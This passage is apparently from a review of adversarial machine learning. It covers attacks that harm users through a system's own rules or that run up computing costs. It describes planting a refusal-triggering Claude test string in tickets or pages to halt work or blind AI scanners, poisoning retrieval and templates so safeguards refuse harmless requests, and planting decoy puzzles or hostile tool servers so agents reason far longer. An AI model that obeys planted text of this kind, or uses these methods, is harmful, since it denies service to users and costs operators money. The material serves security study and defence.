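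They want threat models to describe what the attacker knows about every component of the system and what the attacker can do to it. Someone who knows all of a model's parameters but not how the product prepares images for the model has limited knowledge of the system, even though many papers would call this a white-box attack. Papers had also become inconsistent in how they used the usual terms. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker had no access to similar data, while in another the attacker already had models trained for the same task.

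A description of the attacker's goal should also cover the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues go further than Gilmer and colleagues, writing that goals "need not require fooling the ML model". They mention an attack that exploits the step in which a system shrinks a picture, so that the picture shows one thing at full size and another once shrunk. The classifier correctly labels the shrunken version it receives.

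Their other example is an attack in which researchers projected a human figure onto a road and an automated car stopped. Apruzzese and colleagues say the system responded correctly, because its developers had given priority to anything with a human outline. Evtimov and colleagues discuss the same kind of attack and think a car should reject projected images as invalid, so on their view the car made a mistake. Critics of the standard test can disagree about whether an attack involves an error, but a tester who records whether the attacker made the car stop doesn't have to settle this.

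### Counting the cost

The second main demand of Apruzzese and colleagues is that a threat model should include the cost of an attack. They found that 27% of the papers did not mention costs. Only three gave a cost in dollars, which covered expenses such as projectors or paid queries. They also report that none of the measurements included human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can mislead. In a phishing contest that the team examined, the winners used the fewest queries but were the last to finish.

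A defender's costs depend on who the defender is. Suppose ransomware gets past a malware detector and locks a customer's files, and the criminal behind it demands payment to unlock them. If the customer pays, the criminal gains what the customer loses, but the company that sold the detector may lose very little, because its contract often protects it. If the customer refuses, the company might even earn money by helping to recover the files. Anyone estimating the cost of an attack therefore has to state whose losses the estimate covers.

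Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use costs to argue for a stronger conclusion, that most companies should not build robust models at all. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

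$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) \;>\; c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the harm from the attacks that the robust model stops, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to $pA > z$. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the condition holds only if the robust model loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Training the robust model may also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

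The result depends heavily on the costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in this example can lose up to 8.7 points before it becomes the worse choice. Raff and colleagues recognise this and give loans as an example. A person who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will have moved the money to a country that won't help recover it. They accept that some companies need robust models.

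Real robust models don't stop every attack, but the same comparison works with measured figures. The leading CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has a 5.9-point accuracy loss and 75% robust accuracy. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice when attacks make up more than about 7.3% of inputs. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. These figures only illustrate the method, because CIFAR-10 is a research benchmark and not a product.

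The official with the gory poster doesn't fit into this comparison, because the loss is the same with either model. A company that faces many such attackers would overestimate the value of robustness if it included them in $p$.

### What the criticism leaves standing

The critics reject robust accuracy as evidence that a product is secure, but most still see a use for measuring it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning in general, since errors are worth removing whoever finds them. They also recall that Goodfellow and two others intended the standard test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to carry over. Apruzzese and colleagues think it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, although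 companies may sensibly deal with more common threats first.

A 2022 Twitter exchange, reprinted by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows how practitioners and researchers can address different questions. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that criminals would need few resources to compute an adversarial example. They would need more to build a tool that produces many different attacks that share no telltale marks. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher of such attacks, replied that "we never thought of bypassing a real AV pipeline", meaning a complete antivirus product. He and his colleagues had wanted to show that some models that read a program's raw bytes are much less secure than people think. Berlin's point is compatible with this result, but Sophos can't use the result to decide what to repair first.

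Gradients can be useful for testing even if, as the slogan goes, real attackers don't compute them. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) supports the slogan, reporting that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. But a tester can use gradients to find quickly what an attacker would find by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as the paper's own attack, trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, the gradient search still shows which errors exist, but not how long a real attacker would need to find them.

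The case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues support the critics' argument about costs better than the one about goals, because they all concern evasion, in which the attacker does want a detector to make a mistake. For goals, the critics mostly offer examples such as the fallen sign, which show that an attack without a model error is possible but not how common such attacks are.

Testing whole products also lacks some of the standard test's scientific advantages. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a system that only its owner can access. Even when a product is public, they may be unable to explain the result. Researchers found that altering certain characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations, but they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that prepares the text. Apruzzese and colleagues ask companies to publish diagrams of their systems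 and reward outsiders who report weaknesses, which would help with both problems.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a moderate version of the objection, arguing that attacks on models are real security concerns but do not always show whether an attacker has penetrated the larger system. Robust accuracy is still useful on this view, because comparing the cost of a robust model with the damage it would prevent requires knowing how many attacks it would stop. A well-run narrow test can provide an estimate, as long as real attackers stay within the test's limits.

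## Attacks that use a system's rules to harm its users

The fallen stop sign and most of the critics' other examples are thought experiments. Researchers have also found attacks on real software that harm users by making a system refuse, stop or hide something. Some of these attacks work even when every model in the system gives the right answer. Others need a model to raise a false alarm, but the attacker cares only about the rule that the alarm triggers.

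### A test string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, runs classifiers that monitor Claude's answers as Claude writes them. If a classifier detects content that breaks Anthropic's rules, it cuts the answer off, and the customer's program receives a code that means "refusal". Developers need to test that their programs can handle this. An early version of *Handle streaming refusals*, a public page of Anthropic's instructions for developers, included a long string of characters that always caused a refusal, so that developers could run the test without writing a forbidden request.

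The string also worked when it appeared in text written by someone other than the user. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an outsider could plant it, such as a support ticket, a wiki page or an error log. An employee who asked Claude to summarise a ticket containing the string would then get a refusal. If a company used Claude to sort its tickets or review its code, the string could halt that work too. The attacker only had to put the string in text that Claude would process, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

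A single copy of the string could keep causing refusals. Language models don't retain earlier turns of a conversation, so a chat product usually sends the whole history with each new message. Once the string was in the history, Claude received it with every later message. Anthropic told developers to remove or rewrite the refused turn, and warned that the refusals would continue otherwise. Without that fix, one participant in a group chat could make Claude unusable for everyone else in it.

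The string could also help someone avoid scrutiny. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers a company that has Claude decide which checks to run on a document. If the document contains the string, the run ends before any check starts, and the log may look as though everything finished normally. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) and the security company ESET report that malware authors have tried to stop AI scanners with other text that provokes refusals.

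Some people planted the string on their own pages to keep Claude away. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam from language models, added it to every page of a personal site. When someone asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so a new string could take days to have an effect, and in Aphyr's tests it worked only in text formatted as code. Aphyr used the string as a defence, but it also denied service to readers who wanted a summary of the page, so whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the site owner's wishes or the reader's matter more.

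Either way, the classifier made no mistake. Like the song on the deputy's phone, the string was really there, and Anthropic had built the system to react to it. Frichette blames products that pass untrusted text to Claude without safeguards and doesn't consider Claude itself vulnerable. But Anthropic also contributed by giving developers a test signal that outsiders could send too. It could fix this without making any classifier more accurate, and by May 2026 it had disabled the string. Its current instructions leave the string out. A message that a classifier actually flags can still block a conversation until the product clears the history, so Anthropic now also suggests retrying with a different Claude model.

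Frichette and Olejnik mostly describe what an attacker could do, so the case is better evidence that the method worked than that it did much damage.

### Boxes beside the road

Anthropic could disable the string because nobody's safety depended on it, but in a self-driving car, the rule that an attacker exploits may also prevent collisions.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines the planners in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. The planner decides whether the car should drive on, stop or change lanes. In both systems, it follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, while other components detect the objects around the car.

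Apollo's planner keeps 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object. Suppose that a lane is 2.7 metres wide, the minimum for a city street, and that someone leaves a cardboard box just outside each edge. The planner subtracts the margin on both sides:

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. On a single-lane road the car stops and stays there, although the lane is empty. Without the boxes, the planner would count the full 2.7 metres and the car would drive on.

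Autoware requires even more room, 1.2 metres on each side. In a simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park and fed the sensor recordings to Autoware. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop. A person was driving, so no real car got stuck, but the experiment shows that correct detections of real objects can lead to this decision.

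To look for such flaws automatically, the team had to define when a stop is unjustified. One rule was that the car should keep going if all stationary objects are outside the lanes it plans to use. A search program then moved virtual objects within these rules, favouring arrangements that brought the planner closer to stopping. The program gave the planner the true position of every object, so detection errors could not cause the stops. It found nine flaws. In a follow-up comparison, it took 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws can make a car stop permanently. In one case, Apollo waits at a four-way stop for two bicycles parked off the road, as if they had arrived first.

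This test has much of the precision that researchers value in bounded perturbations. But it measures whether the car stops.

The system as a whole does make an error when it labels an empty lane "blocked", but the error lies in the planner's rules, so a more robust object detector would not correct it. Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues trace the others to excessive caution, such as wide margins or pessimistic guesses about where a pedestrian will go. Narrower margins might cause collisions. The researchers suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed but warn that this is hard to get right.

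A box in the middle of the lane would also stop the car, but human drivers would soon notice it, as they would the fallen stop sign. Boxes at the roadside look like ordinary rubbish, which might suit a competitor or someone who wants to block the street outside a fire station. It is uncertain whether commercial cars have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues mention a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The taxi's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner, but Waymo had not explained the incident publicly.

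### Four goals for an attack on an ad blocker

Some attackers need a model to raise a false alarm. Chung and Mok wrote about such attacks in 2006, and Nelson and colleagues did so in 2008, before research began on small changes to photographs. Ad blocking is a useful example because the same detector attracts attackers with quite different goals.

Ad blockers traditionally recognise advertisements by their web addresses or the page's code, which websites keep changing to avoid detection. Newer ones examine how the page looks. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) attacked seven visual detectors that they had taken from ad blockers and other research or built themselves. Some look for the small logo that marks many advertisements, and others classify the advertisement itself. One works on a screenshot of the whole page. It proposes 10,647 boxes that might contain an advertisement,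 gives each a confidence score, and keeps those above a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5.

**Getting advertisements through.** A website that lives on advertising wants the detector to miss the advertisements. Altering every page separately would be slow, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for one pattern $\delta$ that works on many pages. For each page $x$, they tried to minimise

$$\sum_{b} \max\big(\mathrm{conf}_b(x \odot \delta) - (\tau - \kappa),\; 0\big)$$

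Here $x \odot \delta$ is the page with the pattern applied, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the detector's confidence in box $b$, and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. The sum reaches zero when the confidence in every box is below the threshold by at least $\kappa$. The researchers laid the pattern over entire pages at 99% transparency. The detector then missed every advertisement in 20 screenshots from websites that were not used to make the pattern.

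**Finding out who uses an ad blocker.** Many websites want to show visitors with ad blockers a warning or turn them away. They can put a harmless object on the page as bait and let a script check whether it has disappeared. According to figures that Tramèr and colleagues cite, 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites already used bait of some sort. To make bait for a visual detector, the researchers reversed the search:

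$$\sum_{b} \max\big(\tau + \kappa - \mathrm{conf}_b(x \odot \delta),\; 0\big)$$

This sum shrinks as the detector becomes more confident that advertisements are present. The result was a plain-looking page footer that triggered the detector on 19 of 20 pages. The website uses the false positive to learn something about the visitor.

People whose pages keep breaking may turn their ad blocker off. The researchers made another nearly transparent pattern that caused the detector to report absurdly large advertisements or miss the real ones, so the ad blocker would either hide much of the page or have to stop blocking ads there. Facebook had already used a simpler method, putting hidden "Sponsored" labels in ordinary posts so that ad blockers searching for the label would remove posts by people's friends.

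Tramèr and colleagues altered an image in one user's post so that a screenshot-based ad detector marked a different user's post as an advertisement. The ad blocker would then hide that post from everyone using the blocker. The attack works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to locate advertisements, so an image in one place can affect what it detects in another. Browsers normally prevent content from one source from changing content from another, but an ad blocker has permission to change the whole page. A count of the detector's errors would include this one but would not show that one user had caused another user's post to be hidden.

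One ad blocker, Ad-Highlighter, could harm users even when it classified posts correctly. To check a suspected advertisement on Facebook, it clicked on the "Sponsored" link to see whether it led to the company's advertising rules. Any user can post a link with that title, and Ad-Highlighter would then visit the address from other people's browsers before it classified the post as not an advertisement. The researchers' attempt at this attack failed by luck, because Facebook sends outgoing links through an intermediate page that Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow.

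Tramèr and colleagues also reply to Gilmer and colleagues, who had found no product where attackers would be limited to changes people can't notice. They accept that such limits are often unrealistic but consider them "entirely appropriate" for ad blocking. The ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so attackers can study the detector in full. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the detector, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. Visitors also shouldn't notice anything odd about the page.

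This answer is good, though not perfect, for the first of the four goals and less convincing for the others. One of the logo detectors resisted small changes to the pixels, so the researchers added up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo. Nobody would notice these, but the usual distance measures don't account for them. The footer only has to look unremarkable; it isn't an altered version of anything. A user who wants to hide someone's post can start from any picture. The makers of an ad blocker would therefore learn a lot about missed advertisements from a test with small perturbations, but rather little about sabotage.

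The mix of goals also makes defence harder. Even if an ad blocker could reliably recognise manipulated images, hiding them all would let websites detect the blocker with manipulated bait, while showing them all would let manipulated advertisements through. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that recognising an attack isn't enough to determine how the ad blocker should respond.

### Making a chatbot's safeguard refuse harmless requests

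Companies that offer chatbots often place a safeguard in front of the language model. Llama Guard, for instance, is a separate model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. Researchers mostly study jailbreaks, which get harmful requests past such safeguards. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) instead tried to get harmless requests refused.

Many chat programs wrap the user's words in a template, a piece of fixed text that tells the model how to answer. In the main attack, somebody secretly changes the template. Zhang and colleagues define the ideal result as follows, for a set $M$ of harmless requests:

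$$\forall\, m_u \in M:\quad f(m_u \oplus m_t) = 0 \;\wedge\; f(m_u \oplus g(m_t)) = 1$$

The user's words are $m_u$, the template is $m_t$, and $\oplus$ joins the two. The function $g$ is the attacker's change to the template, and the safeguard $f$ returns 1 for "unsafe". The attacker wants every request to pass with the original template and be flagged as unsafe with the altered one. In the usual robustness test, the attacker can tailor a change to each input, but here the same change must work on requests that the user hasn't written yet.

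The search begins with an openly harmful request, which the safeguard flags in almost any context. A program then repeatedly replaces and deletes words, keeping versions that still cause refusals but are shorter and less obviously harmful. The program can use gradients to choose the words if it has full access to the safeguard; otherwise, it swaps words at random and checks the replies. The table gives the results for text placed at the end of the request.

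| Safeguard or model | Access | Average length of the added text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full (English words only) | 30 characters | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 12 characters | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 14 characters | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 16 characters | 15.5% |

OpenAI built safeguards into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resisted better because it reasons more, but they didn't test this. Texts they had optimised against Llama Guard 3 hardly worked on GPT-4o, which refused only 0.7% of requests. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

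Llama Guard became more vulnerable to the attack between its first and third versions. Across the seven settings that the researchers tested with full access, the average refusal rate rose from 76% to 93%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that training can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless details that happened to appear in harmful examples. An attacker who finds such details can use them to trigger refusals. Two published defences reduced the attack's success rate, but with them the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones, even when there was no attack.

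The weak point of the scenario is that the attacker must change the template, which usually sits in a configuration file on the user's computer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit a software flaw to do this. But someone who can write to a stranger's files could do much worse than make a chatbot refuse. The researchers answer that a few odd words attract less attention than a program that crashes. This may be true at first, but a user who gets only refusals will look for the cause and can then delete the words. It is more believable that an attacker would offer people a doctored template to download, since this requires no access to their computers.

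*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not use the template. Many products search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and give them to the language model. If the collection includes public web pages, an outsider can add to it. The researchers planted short texts with two parts. The first part matched a question users might ask, so that the search would find the text, and the second contained a request that models refuse. In a collection of 5.2 million texts, one planted text per question made eight models refuse between 65% and 97% of the questions they had answered before. In two other collections, the range was 25% to 69%.

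This threat model is more realistic because anyone can edit a wiki, but in this version of the attack, each planted text repeated the exact wording of the question, which an attacker would have to guess. The models were also already old at the time, and GPT-4, probably the strongest of them, refused only about a quarter of the questions in the two other collections. If a product used a small collection of its own documents, outsiders could not plant anything in it.

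### Whether false positives are simply model errors

A defender of the standard test can correctly object that a false positive is a misclassification, which robust accuracy already includes. Zhang and colleagues found their false positives with a gradient method that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks, and a more robust safeguard would presumably make their attack harder. Most of the attacks on ad blockers and safeguards show that attackers can use a model's errors for a further purpose, but not that they can succeed without errors.

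But testers who study jailbreaks or malware have concentrated on harmful inputs that get through. Llama Guard's growing vulnerability suggests that nobody was testing for false positives, where a system blocks harmless inputs. Searching for them only makes sense once a tester knows that somebody would profit from them.

It can also be unclear whether an alarm is false. When Zhang and colleagues begin their search, the added text is harmful and the safeguard is right to flag it. By the end, the text is harmless or meaningless, so the flag is a false positive. The user gets a refusal in both cases. The user also gets a refusal in the attack by Suo and colleagues, whose planted texts contain requests that a model should refuse. Even a safeguard that made no errors would therefore not stop the attacker, who could return to longer and more obvious texts. People would find these more easily, which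 is a benefit, but the user would still get no answer.

The choice of threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other, also affects what each attacker can do. Suppose that the violence detector on the imaginary image-sharing site gives 200 pictures these scores:

| Score | Violent pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 4 |
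| 0.9 | 50 | 1 |

The site deletes every picture that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. An attacker can alter any picture to raise or lower its score by 0.2.

| Threshold | Violent pictures that can stay up | Harmless pictures that an attacker can get deleted | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 47.5% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 15 | 67.5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 70% |

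With a threshold of 0.8, users can disguise every violent picture, because they can lower even a score of 0.9 to 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 solves most of that problem, but it gives the photographer who wants to get a competitor suspended 40 suitable landscapes to choose from instead of five. Robust accuracy rises each time the threshold falls because it adds the two kinds of error together. A site that chose the threshold with the highest robust accuracy would therefore choose the one that suits the photographer best.

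A more robust detector would help against both attackers. If neither attacker could move a score by as much as 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 would let five violent pictures through and put 15 harmless ones at risk.

Language models show a similar trade-off. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), most safety-trained models refuse more harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the training method the paper proposes increased such refusals only slightly in one model and left them unchanged or a little lower in the others. These measurements use ordinary harmless requests, however, whereas an attacker would look for words that make a model refuse.

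## Attacks that overload a pipeline or leak data through its filters

Some attackers want to make a system's answers more expensive for its operator to produce, or to learn something the operator meant to keep private, and don't care whether the answers are right. A robustness test measures neither the computation used to produce a label nor what an outsider could infer from it.

### Inputs that soak up energy

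A neural network can need very different amounts of computation for two inputs of the same size. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that exploits this difference. A sponge example is an input designed to take as much time or energy as possible to process.

Language models are especially vulnerable because they split text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" might become four tokens, or seven with a single typo. A translation model writes its output one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and each step depends on all the tokens so far. An attacker therefore looks for text that splits into many tokens and leads to a long translation. Attackers can add less work to image models. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so the attacker looks for images that produce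 fewer zeros inside the network.

An attacker who can't see inside the model can find slow inputs just by timing its replies. A program sends random texts, keeps the tenth that took longest, and recombines and alters these to make the next batch. A similar search that used knowledge of the model found short inputs that made an English-to-German translator use 28 times as much energy and take 24 times as long as ordinary text of the same size.

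Shumailov and colleagues then attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, using only its response times. They found 50-character inputs that took up to six seconds instead of about a millisecond and produced translations thousands of characters long. The factor of 6,000 is so high largely because the normal time is so short, but six seconds is still slow for 50 characters. Azure gave these translations confidence scores above 0.9, so the scores gave no warning. The researchers advise designers to plan for the most computation an input could require instead of the average.

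### Choosing the expensive path

In a product made of several models, an attacker can also raise costs by changing which models run. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, studied pipelines in which one model's output determines what the later models have to process. The cost of an input $x$ in a system $\mathcal{S}$ is then a sum over the components that it activates:

$$C(\mathcal{S}, x) = \sum_{v \in \pi(x)} c_v \cdot n_v(x)$$

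Here $\pi(x)$ is the path that the input takes through the system, $c_v$ is the cost of running component $v$ once, and $n_v(x)$ is the number of items that reach it. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi^*}\;\; \max_{\substack{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \\ \pi(x+\delta)=\pi^*}} C(\mathcal{S}, x+\delta)$$

The inner search is the same as in the standard robustness test, except that it maximizes computation instead of loss. It considers only perturbations that send the input down a given path. The outer search, which attacks on single models omit, chooses that path.

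One of the pipelines monitors traffic. A detector finds people and cars in each picture, then sends every person to a recognition model and every car to a number plate reader. Recognising a person takes 10.4 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), and reading a plate takes 332. An attacker who made the detector report 100 people who aren't there would add 1,040 GFLOPs, while 100 false cars would add 33,200. Li and colleagues report that attacking the car path multiplied the total computation by 1,254, compared with 41 for the person path.

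Those two results appear only in the paper's worked example, and its measurements show a smaller gap. On the basic traffic pipeline, the attack on cars multiplied the computation by 983 and the attack on people multiplied it by 336, so the choice of path made a difference of about three times instead of thirty. Dividing the total operations by the number of objects gives about 10 GFLOPs per car and 3 per person. A more realistic version of the pipeline used a larger plate reader, but its totals still come to about 23 GFLOPs per plate, far below 332.

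To rank the paths, AESOP divides each component's workload under attack by its normal workload, subtracts one, and sums the results along the path. It then gives each component the same relative weight when searching for a perturbation. Taken literally, this score doesn't reflect the difference between 332 and 10.4, because the workload of a single run cancels out of the ratio. An attacker who wants to cause the most work would do better to compare total workloads.

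The path that requires the most arithmetic may not be the best target for an attacker who wants to cause delay. In the traffic pipeline, attacking the path for people multiplied processing time by 305, while attacking the path for cars multiplied it by only 87, even though the cars required more arithmetic. The system ran the many small recognition jobs for people largely one after another, while the graphics processor could handle the license plates more efficiently.

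In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the models and could change each colour value by up to 4% of its range. The table shows the factor by which the attacks increased resource use above normal.

| Pipeline | Operations, best attack on a single model | Operations, AESOP | Time, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 303 |
| Wildlife monitoring | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
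| Smart-home alerts | 7 | 870 | 2 |
| Expressway surveillance | 117 | 2,407 | 263 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 5 |

The traffic row's totals exactly match those of a run that attacked people, so the row seems to come from that run and probably understates what AESOP can do on traffic.

The path through the wildlife pipeline matters because its detector passes only elephants to a computationally intensive second classifier. If an attack makes the detector report nonexistent animals of any kind, most of those false detections never reach the second classifier. One older attack even slightly reduced the pipeline's computation. In the smart-home pipeline, a language model writes a summary at the end and accounts for most of the normal running time. AESOP multiplied the arithmetic by 870 but only doubled the running time, so an operator who watched response times would notice little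 of the extra computation until it appeared on the bill.

When the attacker had to prepare the pictures on a substitute detector, the number of operations increased by a smaller factor, between 3.6 and 58. In the missing-child pipeline, pictures prepared this way took slightly less time than ordinary ones.

AESOP works only if the detector makes mistakes, so a more robust detector would probably help, though Li and colleagues didn't test one. But robust accuracy would be a poor measure of the damage, because a picture counts as one error whether the detector reports one imaginary car or a thousand.

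The attack also works only if the attacker can adjust the pixels that reach the detector, which is hard to do with a roadside camera. A site that accepts uploads, such as the imaginary image-sharing site, is a more natural target. A user could upload thousands of pictures that really are ambiguous, and the router would send them all to the slower detector. The site would pay for the extra computation even if neither detector made an error.

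### Defences that turn delay into lost data

Li and colleagues tested defences on the realistic traffic pipeline, which used trained models and features of commercial systems. They gave it ten altered pictures.

| Set-up | Pictures per second | Plate readings | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Stricter detection threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
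| Stricter threshold, readings in batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Readings in batches, limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |
| All three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 96.4% |

Raising the confidence threshold does little because the attack produces high-confidence detections. Limiting the size of the queues between the models restores most of the speed, but the system then discards whatever doesn't fit. Li and colleagues conclude that a traffic authority would fail to record about 96% of vehicles during an attack, while the system appeared to run normally. But nearly all the items dropped in this experiment were nonexistent cars. The researchers did not count how many real vehicles were lost. That loss is inferred because the queue drops items whether or not they are real.

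The attacker doesn't have to control all the traffic. A single altered picture among 100 roughly halved the speed, from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures per second. Adding noise to the pictures or smoothing them raised the speed to between 0.52 and 0.58. A filter trained to recognise altered pictures caught the altered picture in three of five runs.

The realistic pipeline was still built in a lab, and the five basic ones also have untrained weights. The basic pipelines can show how work adds up along a path, but not how often a working detector would make the mistakes the attack depends on. As a defense, Li and colleagues suggest giving each path a budget based on its normal share of the work, but they haven't tested this. An overloaded path would still lose data, but its operators would see that it had exceeded its budget.

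### Making language models reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often where the user can't see them. Each token in these steps costs money, and the number of tokens depends on how the model responds to the input. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), such models may reason at length even about 2 + 3.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, added decoy problems to documents that a model would read while answering someone else's question. Sudoku puzzles took three models an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people find harder, took 8,923. The researchers suspect that a model keeps going when it can check many small steps and go back to correct them. Models tended to ignore a decoy that had no purpose, so the planted text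 made a small part of the answer, such as one word, depend on the decoy's solution.

On questions about short encyclopedia passages, the attack increased OpenAI's o1 from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, 46 times as many, and o1 still answered every question correctly. The multiple is so large partly because the questions were easy and took few tokens without the attack. On another set of factual questions, where o1 normally used 570 tokens, the attack multiplied them by 13. Across nine models, accuracy mostly changed by a few points, although one model's score on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

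The researchers also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. Reasoning tokens rose as much as 2.8-fold for Claude Code, 4.3-fold for Codex and 12.7-fold for OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. All the finished programs passed their tests, so a developer who checked only the code would find nothing wrong.

Newer models were not more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7, from February 2025, used 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, so an attacker who wants to do serious financial damage this way needs a page that models read very often.

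Three commercial and open-source guardrails, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the planted texts. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tested "largely ineffective", but paraphrasing the documents worked fairly well at limiting the extra tokens. For a general-purpose decoy, it reduced a sixfold increase to half the normal number of tokens, but accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. For a decoy written to fit its document, the number of tokens was still 1.5 times normal, and accuracy fell from 60% to 40%.

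An attacker can also directly send a prompt that makes the model reason at length. This makes sense when the victim company charges a fixed subscription, because the attacker doesn't pay for the extra tokens. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking prompts that provoke very long reasoning. Such training normally slows down as the prompts improve, because the target model takes longer to answer each one. To avoid this wait, they used a small network that predicts the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. The finished prompts led to an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens.

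In the team's simulation, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic, took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the service for everyone else. If a share $p$ of requests is hostile and each takes $r$ times as much computing time as an ordinary one, their share of the time is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)}$$

For hostile requests to take up 64.3% of the time with $p = 0.1$, each must take about 16 times as long as an ordinary one. In the main tests, the hostile prompts produced only six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries, so they would take up about 42% of the time if every token took equally long. Tokens late in a long answer take longer, so the true share may lie between 42% and 64.3%. The effect also depends on how the text reaches the model. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb in their experiment with o1, it increased reasoning by only 12%.

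Limiting the length of each reply does not fully protect an agent that uses tools, because the agent can produce many replies for one task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the servers that provide such tools. An altered server answers a normal request with a progress notice and asks the agent to call again, writing out a long list in full each time. After enough calls, it returns the correct result. In a simulator, the attack multiplied the number of tokens by 66 to 658. The model Llama 3.3 still succeeded on 96.2% of tasks in one of the two task collections, compared with 98.1% without the attack.

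The attacker has to control a tool that the victim uses, and someone in that position could probably do worse than waste tokens. *OverServe* (2026) needs a less suspicious tool. In one test, the tool truthfully reported how much of a background job remained, and the attacker added a short text to the agent's task. When the job kept receiving updates, the agent kept checking on it, and its calls rose from 5 to 42. The agent still passed all four checks of its work. The result comes from only two runs with updates and two without.

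*Persistent Billable State* (2026), which calls such attacks "denial-of-wallet", points out that researchers measure them in different ways, so the reported multiples can't be used to rank them. A spending limit protects the operator in all these cases, but it can hurt the user, because an agent that spends its allowance on a decoy may stop before finishing the real task.

### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

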